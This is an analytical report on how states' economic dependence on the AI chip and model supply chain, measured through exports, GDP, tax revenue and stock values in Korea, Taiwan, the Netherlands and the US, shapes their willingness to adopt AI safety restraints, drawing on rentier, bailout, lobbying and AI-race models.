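# How economic dependence on the AI industry affects a state's willingness to restrain it

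## What it means for a state to depend on the AI supply chain

South Korea exported $56.4 billion worth of semiconductors in October 2026, almost half of its exports for the month, according to a Bank of Korea report of 30 November covered in The Korea Times' *Korea's chip export boom increasingly reliant on US-led supply chain* (2026). In November, chips made up 51.8% of exports, or $62.98 billion out of $121.64 billion, according to official figures in Hürriyet Daily News' *AI demand drives South Korean exports to record*. Most of these chips are memory, and exports have surged mainly because data centres are being built for artificial intelligence.

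How much South Korea would lose by supporting a binding international limit on AI for the sake of safety depends largely on the kind of limit. A Korean law requiring developers to test their models before release would hardly affect sales at Samsung Electronics and SK hynix, the country's two big chipmakers, because most of their memory chips go into data centres abroad. An international cap on the computing power used to train a model could cost the two companies a large part of their sales and the government a large part of its tax revenue.

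Economic dependence here means the share of a country's exports, output, growth, tax revenue or household wealth that comes from one industry. A restraint is a binding limit that a state places on AI for safety, such as a testing requirement, a licence, a liability rule or a halt. A government that depends on an industry may have reasons to restrain it less. It is hard to say whether governments behave this way with AI, because little research has tested the question directly and most of the evidence comes from older industries.

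Some vocabulary comes from there too. The resource curse is the claim that countries dependent on natural resources tend to have slower growth or worse government. A firm is too big to fail when its collapse would do so much damage that people expect the state to rescue it. A national champion is a firm that a government favours because the country's standing or strategy in an industry depends on it. None of these terms fits AI exactly. Unlike an oil field, which mostly has to keep flowing, a chipmaker has to keep building plants and hiring engineers to maintain its income. But when memory prices run far ahead of costs, as they did in 2026, part of a chipmaker's income is rent, which economists define as income above what it takes to keep the producer in business.

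### Who holds which stage

The AI supply chain is the set of linked industries that make AI possible. It begins with lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. The Dutch company ASML dominates this stage and is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines needed for the most advanced chips. The Japanese companies Nikon and Canon sell older types. China buys many lithography machines but makes few. *New Momentum, Old Problems*, a paper on export controls from the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates that China's own lithography industry meets about 1% of the country's needs. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, sees no competitive threat from Chinese lithography makers, according to Caixin's *光刻机巨头ASML三季度营收创新高 开始接洽2030年订单* (2026).

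Factories use these machines to make logic chips, the processors that do a model's arithmetic. American firms, above all Nvidia, design the processors, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. Henry Storey, writing for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, notes that TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips and also supplies the companies trying to stop relying on Nvidia.

Memory chips hold a model's parameters and working data while the processor runs, and the speed at which data moves between memory and processor typically determines how large a model can be and how fast it can answer. Samsung and SK hynix are the leading producers. Micron, an American firm, and the Chinese firms CXMT and YMTC also make memory. CSIS cites a forecast that data centres will account for 70% of world demand for memory in 2026.

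Processors and memory then go into servers, which go into data centres. Taiwanese companies such as Foxconn, Wistron and Quanta assemble the servers, and Taiwan makes around 90% of the world's AI servers, according to Storey. The largest buyers are American. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) gives a projection of more than $1 trillion of AI investment worldwide in 2026, close to $600 billion of it in the United States. The chain ends with the models sold to users. American developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lead at this stage, and Chinese developers compete with them.

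Some of these stages are chokepoints, meaning they have so few suppliers that one state can cut off the rest. The Netherlands has one in ASML and Taiwan has one in TSMC, while South Korea comes close in memory chips. The United States has fewer of the factories but does most of the spending, which keeps factories in other countries busy.

### Five ways to measure dependence

The share of exports is the measure that newspapers use, because customs offices publish it within days. It has two well-known faults. One is that it counts imported parts. If a Taiwanese firm buys $60 of foreign memory and components, builds them into a server and sells the server for $100, Taiwan's exports rise by $100 and its output by $40. (The memory has by then already counted once, as an export of Korea.)

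The other fault of export share is that it changes with prices. Suppose chips are 25% of a country's exports and their price doubles while shipments stay the same. Chip exports go from 25 to 50, total exports go from 100 to 125, and the chip share rises to 40%. Something like this happened in Korea. *수출 1조달러 시대 열었지만…반도체 의존도 50% 육박* (권, 2026) describes a study by the Korea Institute for Industrial Economics and Trade, which found that chips rose from 35.5% of exports in the first quarter of 2026 to 46.4% in the third and 48.9% in October. The institute attributed about half of the growth in exports to higher prices. Exports of DRAM, the main type of memory, rose 369% by value in the first nine months of the year, while exports of non-memory chips rose 13.1%. *韓 11월 수출 1216억달러 '역대 최대'…반도체가 절반 넘었다* (박, 2026) reports that the contract price of one standard DRAM chip kept rising, from $45 in July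 to $51 in November.

Dependence should be measured both with and without a correction for price. A price boom exaggerates how many Koreans work in chips, but it also brings in money, which a finance ministry worried about its revenue is right to consider. The price effect mostly changes how long the dependence is likely to last.

An industry's share of exports can also rise because other exports shrink. Around 80% of Taiwan's exports are now chips, servers and related hardware, up from half before the pandemic. Storey adds that the rest of its exports have fallen by 40% since 2022, as makers of machinery, metals and chemicals lost ground to Chinese competitors and struggled to match the wages in technology. Korea's exports other than chips grew by 35% in the year to November. Taiwan therefore has less to fall back on than Korea, and would even if the industry's share of exports were the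 same in both countries.

Measuring an industry's share of gross domestic product (GDP) avoids double counting, because statisticians subtract what each firm buys from others. But the detailed accounts take a long time to appear, and a boom can change the share before they do. Until then, export and sales figures give an upper limit, because they include the value of imported machines, parts and materials. Exports equal about half of South Korea's GDP, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's exports hit all-time high in November on AI boom* (2026), and chips make up about half of exports, so chip exports equal roughly a quarter of GDP. The limit is far lower for the Netherlands. *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that ASML sold €11.7 billion worth of machines and services in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, its annual sales would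 equal about 4% of Dutch GDP, which is somewhat more than €1.1 trillion.

The share of growth is the measure that politicians quote. It measures only change, so a country with an enormous AI industry that had stopped expanding would score zero. It also swings widely when total growth is low, because dividing by a small number makes any contribution look huge. Taiwan's economy was 14.36% larger in the third quarter of 2026 than a year before, and the Taiwan Institute of Economic Research expects growth of 12.34% for the whole year, according to EconoTimes' *TIER Raises Taiwan's 2026 GDP Estimate to 12.34% on AI Demand* (2026). The institute expects 6.45% in 2027, mostly because 2026 sets such a high base for comparison. Growth of this kind slows even without regulation, so a government that limited AI in 2027 might get the blame for a slowdown that was coming anyway.

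Of the measures of dependence, the share of tax revenue is closest to what a finance minister would notice. Korea's government forecasts 216.7 trillion won of corporate tax in 2027, up from 101.3 trillion in 2026 and more than the 180 trillion it expects from income tax. *Korea's corporate tax revenue to top $149 bil. in 2027* (Park, 2026) attributes the surge largely to Samsung and SK hynix. The increase would be 29% of the two taxes' combined revenue in 2027. But corporate tax revenue fell from 103.6 trillion won in 2022 to 62.5 trillion in 2024, when the chip market slumped, and the government now plans a fund to set aside part of the windfall. The corporate tax totals cover every company in Korea, so they overstate what chip companies pay, though they leave out the income tax that chip workers pay.

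California, which makes its own AI laws and has to balance its own budget, depends on AI mainly through share prices. Its technology companies pay staff partly in stock, which is taxed as ordinary income when employees receive it, and employers withhold tax on it as they do on wages. The Legislative Analyst's Office, the legislature's nonpartisan fiscal adviser, estimated in December 2025 that this stock pay yields about 10% of all income tax withholding, or roughly $10 billion a year. According to posts in the office's *California Economy and Taxes*, that share rose from 6% in 2023 to about 10% in the first half of 2024 and has stayed there since. Withholding makes up about 70% of income tax, so stock pay accounts for about 7% of all income tax.

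Seven per cent almost certainly understates the state's dependence. Californians also pay tax when they sell shares at a profit, and the State of California's budget revision of May 2026 put those gains at $287 billion for 2025, equal to 8% of all personal income in the state. Not all of the gains came from technology shares. Part of the dependence also cannot be traced. When the stock market dropped in late 2022, withholding fell by nearly $3 billion from a year earlier, but stock pay at the big technology firms explained little of the fall, and employment and wages were flat.

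The projected effect of a market crash gives a better idea of California's total dependence. In the main forecast of the Legislative Analyst's Office's *The 2027-28 Budget* (2026), the state has a $2 billion deficit at the end of 2027–28. If the market peaks at the end of 2026 and crashes over the following year, annual deficits exceed $30 billion. For 2028–29, *Becerra faces $2 billion budget deficit as potential AI bust looms* (Yu, 2026) reports a deficit of $15 billion in the main forecast and $35 billion after a crash. The difference of $20 billion a year is about twice the tax on stock pay. A collapse from any cause would have this effect, and a modest safety law would be very unlikely to cause one. But a legislator who believed that a law would lower share prices would have these deficits in mind.

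The last of the five measures, the share of stock-market value, affects households through their savings and pensions. According to the Congressional Research Service, eight companies with large AI businesses, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet, make up more than 40% of the value of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies. This figure is a very rough measure of dependence on AI because it includes all of Apple, which mostly sells phones, and all of Amazon's shops. Stock-market value also depends on what investors expect companies to earn, so unlike a factory, it can disappear within a month.

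### How much of American growth is AI?

One claim put AI's share of US economic growth in early 2026 at 75%. Other estimates run from about an eighth to somewhat over half, and differences in accounting methods can explain much of the gap. David Sacks, who advised President Trump on AI, cited the industry's share of growth as an argument against slowing the industry down.

GDP is consumption plus investment plus government purchases plus exports, minus imports:

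$$\text{GDP} = C + I + G + X - M$$

If an economy grows by 2% in a year when AI investment rises by an amount equal to 1.5% of GDP, dividing the second figure by the first attributes 75% of growth to AI. But if two thirds of the new equipment came from abroad, imports also rose by 1% of GDP. The investment then added only 0.5% of GDP to domestic production, which is 25% of growth.

Taiwan makes nine in ten of the world's AI servers, so the subtraction for imports has to be large. *How AI spending is impacting the U.S. economy*, from the Economic Policy Institute, calls its size "an open and important question". The institute, a left-leaning think tank in Washington, estimates that AI investment adds over a percentage point to growth, including the extra spending of people whose shares have gone up. Oliver Allen of the forecasting firm Pantheon Macroeconomics gives a low-end estimate, reported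 in *Without AI spending, U.S. corporate investment in equipment would be negative* (Edwards, 2026). He attributes to AI-related sectors 0.3 points of the 2.5% average growth in the first three quarters of 2025, or 12% of it. Storey attributes more than half of current growth to AI.

These estimates conflict less than they seem to. Allen's number is for 2025, before spending rose further in 2026, and it leaves out the shareholders' spending, which he thinks is real but discusses separately. One full percentage point out of 2.5% growth would be 40%. A share near that looks easier to defend than 75%, though a firm figure for imports could still change it a lot.

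Even with the right percentage, Washington could not work out what a limit on AI would cost. If a limit cancelled a data centre, US investment and imports would both fall by the value of the imported servers, and Taiwan and Korea would bear that part of the loss. Some of the builders and capital would move to other projects, and the central bank could cut interest rates, as the Economic Policy Institute recommends if AI spending slows and a recession follows. But there was little sign that other industries were ready to replace AI investment. In the last quarter of 2025, investment in computers and communications equipment rose 61% while investment in other equipment fell 17%. AI may have crowded out other investment, or that investment may have been weak for other reasons. The figures are consistent with both explanations, and the cost of a limit is quite different in each case.

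### The latest figures

| Place | Measure | Figure | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Chips, servers and related hardware as a share of exports | about 80% | 2026 | Storey |
| Taiwan | Growth of the whole economy on a year earlier | 14.36% | third quarter of 2026 | EconoTimes |
| South Korea | Chips as a share of exports | 51.8% | November 2026 | Hürriyet Daily News |
| South Korea | Corporate tax from all firms | 216.7 trillion won | forecast for 2027 | Park |
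| Netherlands | ASML's sales | €11.7 billion, about 4% of Dutch output with imported parts included | third quarter of 2026 | Gore-Langton (sales only) |
| United States | AI-related sectors' part in growth | 0.3 of 2.5 percentage points | first three quarters of 2025 | Edwards |
| United States | Eight AI-related firms as a share of the S&P 500 | over 40% | August 2026 | Congressional Research Service |
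| California | Technology stock pay as a share of income tax withholding | about 10%, or $10 billion a year | 2025 | Legislative Analyst's Office |
| California | Capital gains compared with personal income | 8%, or $287 billion | 2025 | State of California |

No single column is enough to rank these places by dependence, but Taiwan and Korea seem to depend on the supply chain far more than the Netherlands does, on any measure of trade or output. The United States and California are exposed more through share prices, so their exposure could shrink or grow very fast.

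### One industry, one firm, one customer

A country can concentrate its economy in several ways, with different consequences for policy. Korea has concentrated on one industry, chips, so any measure that hurts chips also hurts its overall trade balance. Its ten largest product groups made up 66% of exports in the first nine months of 2026, up from 50.2% in 2024, when the figure was 28.5% for Germany and 27.4% for China, according to 권.

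Lithography accounts for at most 4% of Dutch output, so it matters less to the Dutch economy than memory chips do to Korea's. But nearly all of it belongs to one company, ASML, whose management can call a minister and talk about moving abroad. ASML has done much of this in its lobbying. Korea is also becoming more dependent on a few firms, with ten companies now accounting for more than 60% of its exports for the first time.

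Dependence on a foreign customer is harder to see, because trade statistics record where goods are shipped, not who pays for the final product. By destination, China is still Korea's biggest buyer, with $30.62 billion of goods in November against $26.22 billion for the United States, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's monthly exports hit $121.6 bil. in November on record chip sales* (2026). The Bank of Korea's figures for AI-related exports even seem to show healthy diversification. *Korea's chip exposure to US tech giants deepens* (Im, 2026) reports that between 2023 and the year to June 2026, China's share of these exports fell from 33.3% to 26.8%, while Taiwan's rose from 8% to 14.8% and that of the United States from 9.8% to 15.8%.

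This did not reassure the bank's economists, because much of the high-bandwidth memory that Korea ships to Taiwan, where it is joined to processors, ends up in the United States. SK hynix is the clearest example. Over the past year, half of the memory exports from its two Korean production sites went to Taiwan and 41% to China and Hong Kong, yet the United States provided 69% of the company's revenue last year. The bank also found that four memory products accounted for about 77% of the growth in Korea's exports since 2023. It listed the risks as cuts in investment by the big American technology companies, falling memory prices, trouble at factories overseas, and shortages of equipment and materials. A safety limit on AI in the United States would affect Korea through such cuts in investment, and the Korean government would have had no vote on the limit.

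The same problem explains why sources disagree about China's share of ASML's sales. The Taipei Times (2025) gives 42% for the third quarter of 2025, a figure from ASML's own presentation, while CSIS gives 27% for 2025. The 42% is China's share of net system sales. Investing.com's *ASML Q3 2025 slides* explains that these are sales of new machines, counted by where ASML shipped them. They exclude servicing and upgrades, which ASML (2025) reports separately and includes in its total sales of €7.5 billion for that quarter. The 27% is China's share of revenue for the whole year. China's share of new machine sales in the second quarter of 2025 was also 27%, which makes the two measures easy to confuse. Some machines shipped to China may also belong to foreign companies, since Samsung and SK hynix run factories there.

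The yearly figure is a better measure of what the Netherlands has at stake, though it is probably still higher than the actual loss would be. ASML expected Chinese demand to fall significantly in 2026, and by October its other customers were asking for more machines than it could build, so it would soon have found another buyer for a machine it could not sell to China.

### Safety restraints and security controls

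Most of the limits that governments have placed on this supply chain so far are export controls, which forbid sales abroad or require a license for them, usually for national security. A typical example is the MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress in spring 2026 that would extend American restrictions on chipmaking equipment to allied countries, with ASML, Nikon and Canon as its main targets. According to CSIS, the bill's stated goal is to close the gaps through which China obtains advanced tools. The Netherlands and Japan had already restricted exports by their toolmakers, partly under American pressure. Export controls like these limit who may have the technology, whereas a safety restraint limits what anyone, including the state's own companies, may do with it.

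Export controls and safety limits can overlap. Fewer chips in a country mean fewer places where somebody could train a dangerous model, and officials who track chips for security reasons could one day use the same records to enforce a cap on training. But export controls have different motives and different politics. When the Dutch government stops a sale to China, it gives up income from an industry it depends on, which is evidence that dependence does not rule out every limit. This is only weak evidence that a state would limit the industry for safety, because the government is responding to an ally and worried about a rival, and the industry remains free to sell as much as it can to everyone else.

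A security control can even raise a state's revenue. The Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC rely heavily on ASML's machines, and CSIS warns that cutting the two companies off would push up memory prices, which had already risen by about 90% in the first quarter of 2026. ASML would lose customers. But unless China retaliated against Samsung's and SK hynix's factories in China, the two Korean companies would sell the same chips for more, and South Korea would collect tax on the difference. A global cap on computing power for AI would instead push memory prices down.

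## Theory: how dependence changes the price of restraint

A government deciding whether to limit AI has to weigh what it would lose now against a disaster that may never happen. Dependence on the industry can increase that loss. Most of the theory about how this happens comes from work on oil, banks or tariffs, so its assumptions may not hold for a country that sells chips or models.

### Living on rent

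A rentier state gets most of its income from rents rather than from taxing its people's work. The economist Hossein Mahdavy developed the idea in 1970 from the case of Iran, and Beblawi (1987), in *The Rentier State in the Arab World*, turned it into a four-condition test. Rent must predominate in the economy. It must come from abroad, because rent that citizens pay each other only redistributes income that the domestic economy still has to produce. Only a few people must generate it, while everyone else distributes or spends it. The government must be its main recipient. A Belfer Center (2026) paper on the Middle East still defines rents in nearly the same way.

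In the Arab oil states of the 1980s, oil brought in more than 90% of budget revenue and at least 95% of export earnings, but employed no more than 2 or 3% of the workforce. Their governments therefore needed almost no taxes, and Beblawi argues that people who pay no taxes demand much less say in politics. The governments also spent the oil money on public jobs, free services and land bought at inflated prices, so people outside the oil industry came to live off it too.

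Karl (2007), in *The Political Challenge of Escaping the Resource Curse*, makes the same argument starting with states that relied on taxes. European rulers needed taxes to pay for wars, their subjects resisted, and the rulers eventually found it in their interest to disclose the state's finances and give taxpayers a voice. Oil states never had to make that bargain with their subjects and negotiated with foreign oil companies instead.

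The point in this literature that seems most relevant to safety rules comes from *The Perils of the Petro-State* (Karl 1999), which argues that oil exporters tend to put the industry's needs above everything else and that their rulers "lose the capacity to say no". Karl is mostly talking about saying no to people who want money. Her example is a Venezuelan finance minister who asked how he could tell someone powerful that there was none when everybody knew about the oil. Her argument plausibly extends to regulation, because a government that has already committed its oil income cannot afford a rule that would reduce it. The same would apply to any government that commits a windfall to permanent spending, whether or not it is a rentier state. By this reasoning, South Korea's plan to put part of its chip windfall into a fund should make a later limit on AI easier to bear.

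Neither South Korea nor Taiwan passes Beblawi's test. Their chip money comes from abroad and part of it is rent, but private companies receive it and the government takes a share in tax. Beblawi explicitly excludes open trading economies in which most people help to produce the wealth. Karl sets a stricter limit, applying her argument only to countries that live off exporting a commodity with very high rents. This excludes the United States, even though it has always produced a lot of oil. So the theory's claims about budgets apply reasonably well to the chip exporters, but its claims about politically quiet citizens don't, because Koreans and Taiwanese pay income tax and vote.

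### Expecting a rescue

Another line of argument starts from what a government does when an important industry gets into trouble. Farhi and Tirole, in *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch and Systemic Bailouts*, model banks that fund long-term assets with short-term loans, which is profitable until the lenders stop renewing. The central bank can then help by lowering interest rates, but lower rates reach every bank, including the careful ones. The benefit of lowering rates grows with the amount that banks have borrowed, while the harm to the rest of the economy is largely fixed.

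Suppose a rescue costs the economy $10 billion however many banks need it, and avoids $3 billion of losses for each bank in trouble. If two banks have been reckless, a rescue would avoid only $6 billion of losses, so the government lets them fail. If four have been reckless, it would avoid $12 billion, so the government steps in. A banker who sees four competitors taking the risk can therefore expect a rescue if he takes it too, and would give up profit by staying careful. Banks end up choosing the same risks, and by then, as Farhi and Tirole put it, the authorities "have little choice but intervening". A promise to let them fail wouldn't help, because everyone knows the government will want to break it once the crisis comes.

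The risk of having to rescue investors would make a state reluctant to restrain AI only if many firms, lenders and savers were betting on the industry at once and the government expected to cover some of their losses. A safety halt would then leave the government with a rescue to fund as well as less tax revenue. The American stock market is concentrated enough for the first condition to look reasonable, but the second is less certain. Falling share prices make people poorer but don't set off a run as a failing bank does, so the pressure for a rescue would depend largely on how much of the data-centre boom was financed by debt.

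Farhi and Tirole also argue for acting early. Because the government will end up paying, they say it should require banks to hold a minimum of liquid assets and should check the quality of those assets. A government that expected to pay for a crash in AI could likewise limit how much its banks and pension funds put into data centres. This financial rule would not directly affect how dangerous the models are, but it would lower the cost of a later safety limit.

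### What an industry can buy

Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman's "Protection for Sale" (1994) is about tariffs. In their model a government cares about the contributions it receives, $C$, and about the welfare of the whole public, $W$:

$$G = C + \beta W$$

Each organised industry offers the government an amount of money that depends on which policy the government chooses. As a result, the government behaves as if a dollar for an organised industry were worth $1 + \beta$ and a dollar for anyone else $\beta$. If $\beta$ is 1, the industry's dollar counts double. An organised industry also gets more protection the more it produces relative to imports of the same goods. If every citizen belonged to some lobby, the extra weights would cancel out.

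The argument assumes that one side is better organised than the other, which is easy to believe in the case of AI safety. A limit would cost a few rich companies money, while the people it would save from a future disaster don't know who they are. It is less clear how much influence the companies' money buys. When Pinelopi Goldberg and Giovanni Maggi fitted the model to American trade barriers in 1999, they found that the government gave public welfare many times the weight of contributions, which would put the industry's extra weight close to zero. Besides contributing money, though, a chip company can build a factory in a minister's region, or talk about building it abroad, as ASML did.

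### A simple model

The following model is an illustration, and its numbers are made up. A state restrains AI if

$$a\,p\,(L + sK) > (1+m)\,s\,e$$

The left side is what the state expects to gain in a year, as a share of national income. $p$ is the yearly chance of a disaster, $L$ is the national loss it would cause, in years of national income, $s$ is the industry's share of national income, and $K$ is the number of years of industry income that the disaster would also destroy. The gain is only a fraction $a$ of the expected loss, because the state's own restraint removes only some of the risk.

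The right side is the cost of restraint, which takes a fraction $e$ of the industry's income. The government gives that loss an extra political weight $m$. If $m = 0$, it treats a dollar lost by the industry like any other dollar. Lobbying raises $m$, and so does a budget that relies heavily on the industry's taxes. An expected rescue raises $e$, because the government has to cover losses that spread beyond the industry.

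Suppose restraint costs the industry 5% of its income ($e = 0.05$) and the government counts that loss double ($m = 1$). A disaster has a 2% chance of happening each year and would cost half a year's national income ($L = 0.5$) and five years of the industry's income ($K = 5$). The state acting alone can remove a fifth of the risk ($a = 0.2$).

If the industry makes up 2% of the economy, the gain is 0.2 × 0.02 × (0.5 + 0.02 × 5), or 0.24% of national income. The cost is 2 × 0.02 × 0.05, or 0.20%, so the state restrains AI. If the industry makes up 20%, the gain rises to 0.6% but the cost rises to 2%, and the state leaves AI alone. The switch comes where the two sides are equal, at

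$$s^* = \frac{a\,p\,L}{(1+m)\,e - a\,p\,K}$$

which is 2.5% of the economy with these numbers.

If the state instead holds a chokepoint, or acts together with all the others, its restraint removes the whole risk ($a = 1$). The state with the 20% industry then gains 3% from restraint, at the same cost of 2%, so it restrains AI. It would do so for any $a$ above two thirds.

| Industry's share of the economy | What changes | Gain (% of national income) | Cost (% of national income) | Restrains? |
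|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | nothing | 0.24 | 0.20 | yes |
| 20% | nothing | 0.60 | 2.00 | no |
| 20% | restraint removes the whole risk ($a = 1$) | 3.00 | 2.00 | yes |
| 20% | the industry has no extra weight ($m = 0$) | 0.60 | 1.00 | no |
| 20% | buyers abroad bear four fifths of the cost ($e = 0.01$) | 0.60 | 0.40 | yes |
| 20% | the disaster costs five years of national income ($L = 5$) | 2.40 | 2.00 | yes |

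Removing all of the industry's political influence ($m = 0$) would not change the dependent state's decision. At 20% of the economy, the industry's losses are a large part of the nation's losses, so even an honest government acting alone would hesitate to restrain it. Without that influence, a state stops choosing restraint when the industry reaches 6.7% of the economy instead of 2.5%, so lobbying reforms would help only between those two shares.

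The size of the disaster matters far more. Half a year's national income is a terrible loss, but many people who worry about AI fear much worse, up to the death of everyone. Once $L$ is above four years of national income, the dependent state restrains AI even on its own. So dependence should most influence governments that expect an AI disaster to be serious but limited. Dependence may also affect their estimate of the risk. In the model, $p$ is known, but real governments have to ask experts, and in a country with a big AI industry many of those experts work for it. That could lower the official estimate, but it could also mean that officials hear about dangers sooner.

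A dependent state's willingness to restrain the industry also varies with the kind of restraint. A duty to test models before release might cost the industry 0.5% of its income instead of 5%. The state would then accept the duty even if it removed only 7% of the risk. Dependence would therefore probably show first in which limits a state accepts, with cheap duties passing and expensive caps failing. A simple count of AI laws could miss this effect.

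### When dependence favours restraint

As the industry's share of the economy grows, each extra unit of $s$ adds $apK$ to the gain from restraint and $(1+m)e$ to the cost. Dependence makes a state more willing to restrain AI whenever the gain grows faster:

$$a\,p\,K > (1+m)\,e$$

In the example the left side is 0.02 and the right side is 0.10, so dependence works against restraint. With $a = 1$ both sides are 0.10 and dependence stops mattering, since restraint is worth 1% of national income to every state, whatever the size of its industry. If the government also gave the industry no extra weight, the more dependent state would be more willing to restrain it, because it would lose more from a disaster that turned the world against AI. But this is a reason for restraint only if restraint works, and restraint by one state alone often won't.

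Patience matters too, because restraint costs money every year, while the disaster may be a long way off. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) analyses two firms that each choose how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to a flat-out race, when a disaster would permanently end both firms' profits. A higher risk of disaster, faster progress in safety and a lower discount rate (less preference for money now over money later) all favour going slowly. The paper suggests that the results might also apply to the United States and China. Five years of lost chip income should worry a government with a long-term savings fund more than one facing an election next spring.

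Market power can greatly lower the cost of restraint to a state. When customers have no other supplier, a producer can add the cost of a safety rule to its prices. ASML, which has more orders than it can fill, could probably do this. If foreign buyers bear four fifths of the cost, $e$ falls to 0.01 and even the state with the 20% industry restrains AI by itself. The buyers' governments may well object.

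A limit on supply can even earn money. If a quota cuts the number of chips sold by 10% and the price rises by 20%, revenue goes up by 8%, because 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08. The oil exporters' cartel OPEC has restricted production for this kind of reason. In the model, $e$ becomes negative, and the state would want the quota even with no risk of disaster. But a government seeking revenue will choose the quota that raises the most, which need not be the safest one. Only limits on supply can raise revenue this way, since a cap on training would lower chip prices.

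Rules can sometimes leave the regulated firms better off. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a company that builds a general-purpose AI system and another that adapts it for a particular use, with the two sharing the revenue. Suitable standards for both companies can improve safety, performance and both companies' profits, by acting as a commitment that neither could make alone. But a weak minimum standard for the adapter alone can make the finished product less safe than it would be with no rule, because the builder can neglect safety, knowing that the adapter will have to bring the product up to the standard.

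A model developer often gains from a rule that applies only to the firms that adapt its models, because it can leave the work to them and still take its share of the revenue. A state that depends economically on its model developers therefore has a reason to prefer this kind of rule, which it could still count as a restraint even though it is the only arrangement that can backfire.

It is unclear how general the backfiring is. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) adds competition among the adapters and makes different assumptions about what safety costs. Under these assumptions, minimum standards raise investment in safety whichever firms they apply to. But strict standards also cut profits and could make the AI model's provider leave the market, a risk that a dependent state would take into account.

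### Competition and the value of acting alone

Everything so far depends heavily on $a$, the part of the risk that one state's restraint removes. Most of the formal work on this is about competing firms. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) assumes that firms are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people, and that being first is worth an enormous amount. Each firm splits limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of winning, and safety, which lowers the chance of a catastrophe. The catastrophe would hit every firm, whoever caused it.

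When more firms share the same total resources, each puts a larger fraction into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and the risk is higher. Above a critical number of firms, the race continues even though the firms themselves can expect to lose by achieving AGI. Dziuda explains in an article from UChicago Harris (2026) that a firm may as well try to win, because the others are racing anyway and a catastrophe would hit it even if it stayed out.

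Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a firm staying out of the race faces a 30% chance of a catastrophe in which it loses 100, an expected loss of 30. If it joins, the chance of catastrophe rises to 32%, but if there is no catastrophe, it has a one in five chance of winning a prize worth 50. Its expected loss is then 32 minus 0.68 × 0.2 × 50, or about 25. So it joins, though it would have much preferred that nobody raced. A government whose economy depends on AI could easily be in the same position, with national income as the prize.

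The same model suggests that acting first may help. If one firm can convincingly commit to caution, the others should slow down too, in which case $a$ is larger than the firm's own share of the risk. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) is less encouraging. In its model, rivals slow only part of the way when one lab holds back, and with a different kind of prize they might not slow at all. Gan calibrates the model to three labs passing through a "takeoff" period, which starts when AI can automate the engineering of AI and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. The labs take 18 months to pass through this period when they race, and would take 69 months under a common rule chosen for their joint benefit.

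In Gan's scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 75% if the labs race and 4.1% under the common rule, so the rule removes about 95% of the risk. Making every lab use a quarter of its computing power for safety, without limiting speed, lowers the chance only to 53.6%, a reduction of less than a third. These figures are scenario inputs, not forecasts, but they suggest that joint action under the wrong rule can fall well short of the two-thirds reduction in risk that the dependent state in the example needs.

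Gan also attributes the speed of the labs' race to two causes. Each lab bears only part of the danger it creates, and each wants to win. Depending on the assumed level of risk, the wish to win explains 44 to 65% of the difference in catastrophe risk between racing and coordination. These figures are averages over the two orders in which he removes the causes. If states resemble labs, a country with more income that depends on leading in AI should be harder to slow down. The estimate deserves some caution because Gan sets the strength of the contest to match the racing speed he has assumed.

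Other models give different results about how the number of competitors affects restraint. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), too much activity crosses an unknown threshold and threatens everyone's survival. Two competitors are enough to create the danger, and adding more makes the players less reckless. The most reckless player alone determines which levels of activity can last. If that holds for states, the outcome depends on the country in the supply chain that is least willing to restrain the industry, rather than on the countries' average dependence. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that competition can lead firms to release AI too early, but also that firms may hold back too long while they wait to learn from their rivals' experiments.

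Cutting the supply of chips does not always reduce risk either. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but with few competitors it can also reduce the risk, because firms spend some of the extra resources on safety. In such a market, a limit on computing power could increase the risk, in which case $a$ would be negative.

They also suggest that companies that race hard might ask for regulation because a rule that binds everybody removes the pressure to cut corners. An industry's extra weight $m$ would then count against a national limit but could count in favour of the same limit worldwide. A dependent government might therefore block a national law and sincerely support a treaty. It might instead support the treaty because it expects it to fail, and outsiders would find it hard to tell which motive it had.

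### The intelligence curse

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine apply rentier theory to AI. They argue that states and companies invest in people because people bring in taxes and profits, or because they can threaten those in power. Oil weakens the first reason, since a state with oil can earn money without educating anyone. AI that does people's jobs better and more cheaply would remove that reason almost everywhere. States would then get their revenue from corporate taxes on AI companies and the firms that use their systems, and would lose their incentive to pay for schools or support the unemployed.

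Drago and Laine expect this curse to be stronger than the oil curse. AI doesn't run out, so a state has less reason to diversify. It could also replace officials and soldiers, which would make a revolt less of a threat. Their main example of a country that escaped the oil curse is Norway, which had a stable democracy and a capable, fairly honest civil service before it found oil. They advise other countries to build such institutions early, or to keep an economy in which human work still matters.

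Their conclusion is about whether governments will look after their citizens, and it doesn't settle whether governments will restrain AI. If citizens lose their bargaining power, they can't insist on safety rules. A government that no longer needs them may also care less about harm to them, which in the model means a smaller $L$. But it would still care about the industry that funds it. With $L = 0$ and $a = 1$, the state with the 20% industry has a gain of exactly 2% against a cost of 2%. It might restrain AI, but only to prevent disasters that threatened its income.

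The argument also depends on AI replacing most human labour. The first version of Drago's *The Intelligence Curse* excluded ordinary technologies because they need regular people to use them. This makes one warning sign in the later version, by Drago and Laine, unreliable. They say the curse is taking hold when a state's revenue looks less like that of the average rich country, where corporate taxes brought in 11.5% in 2022, and more like that of Norway, where oil brings in about 30%, or Saudi Arabia, where it brings in about 75%. By that sign, South Korea's chip windfall would already count as the curse, even though high memory prices caused it and the industry still competes for engineers.

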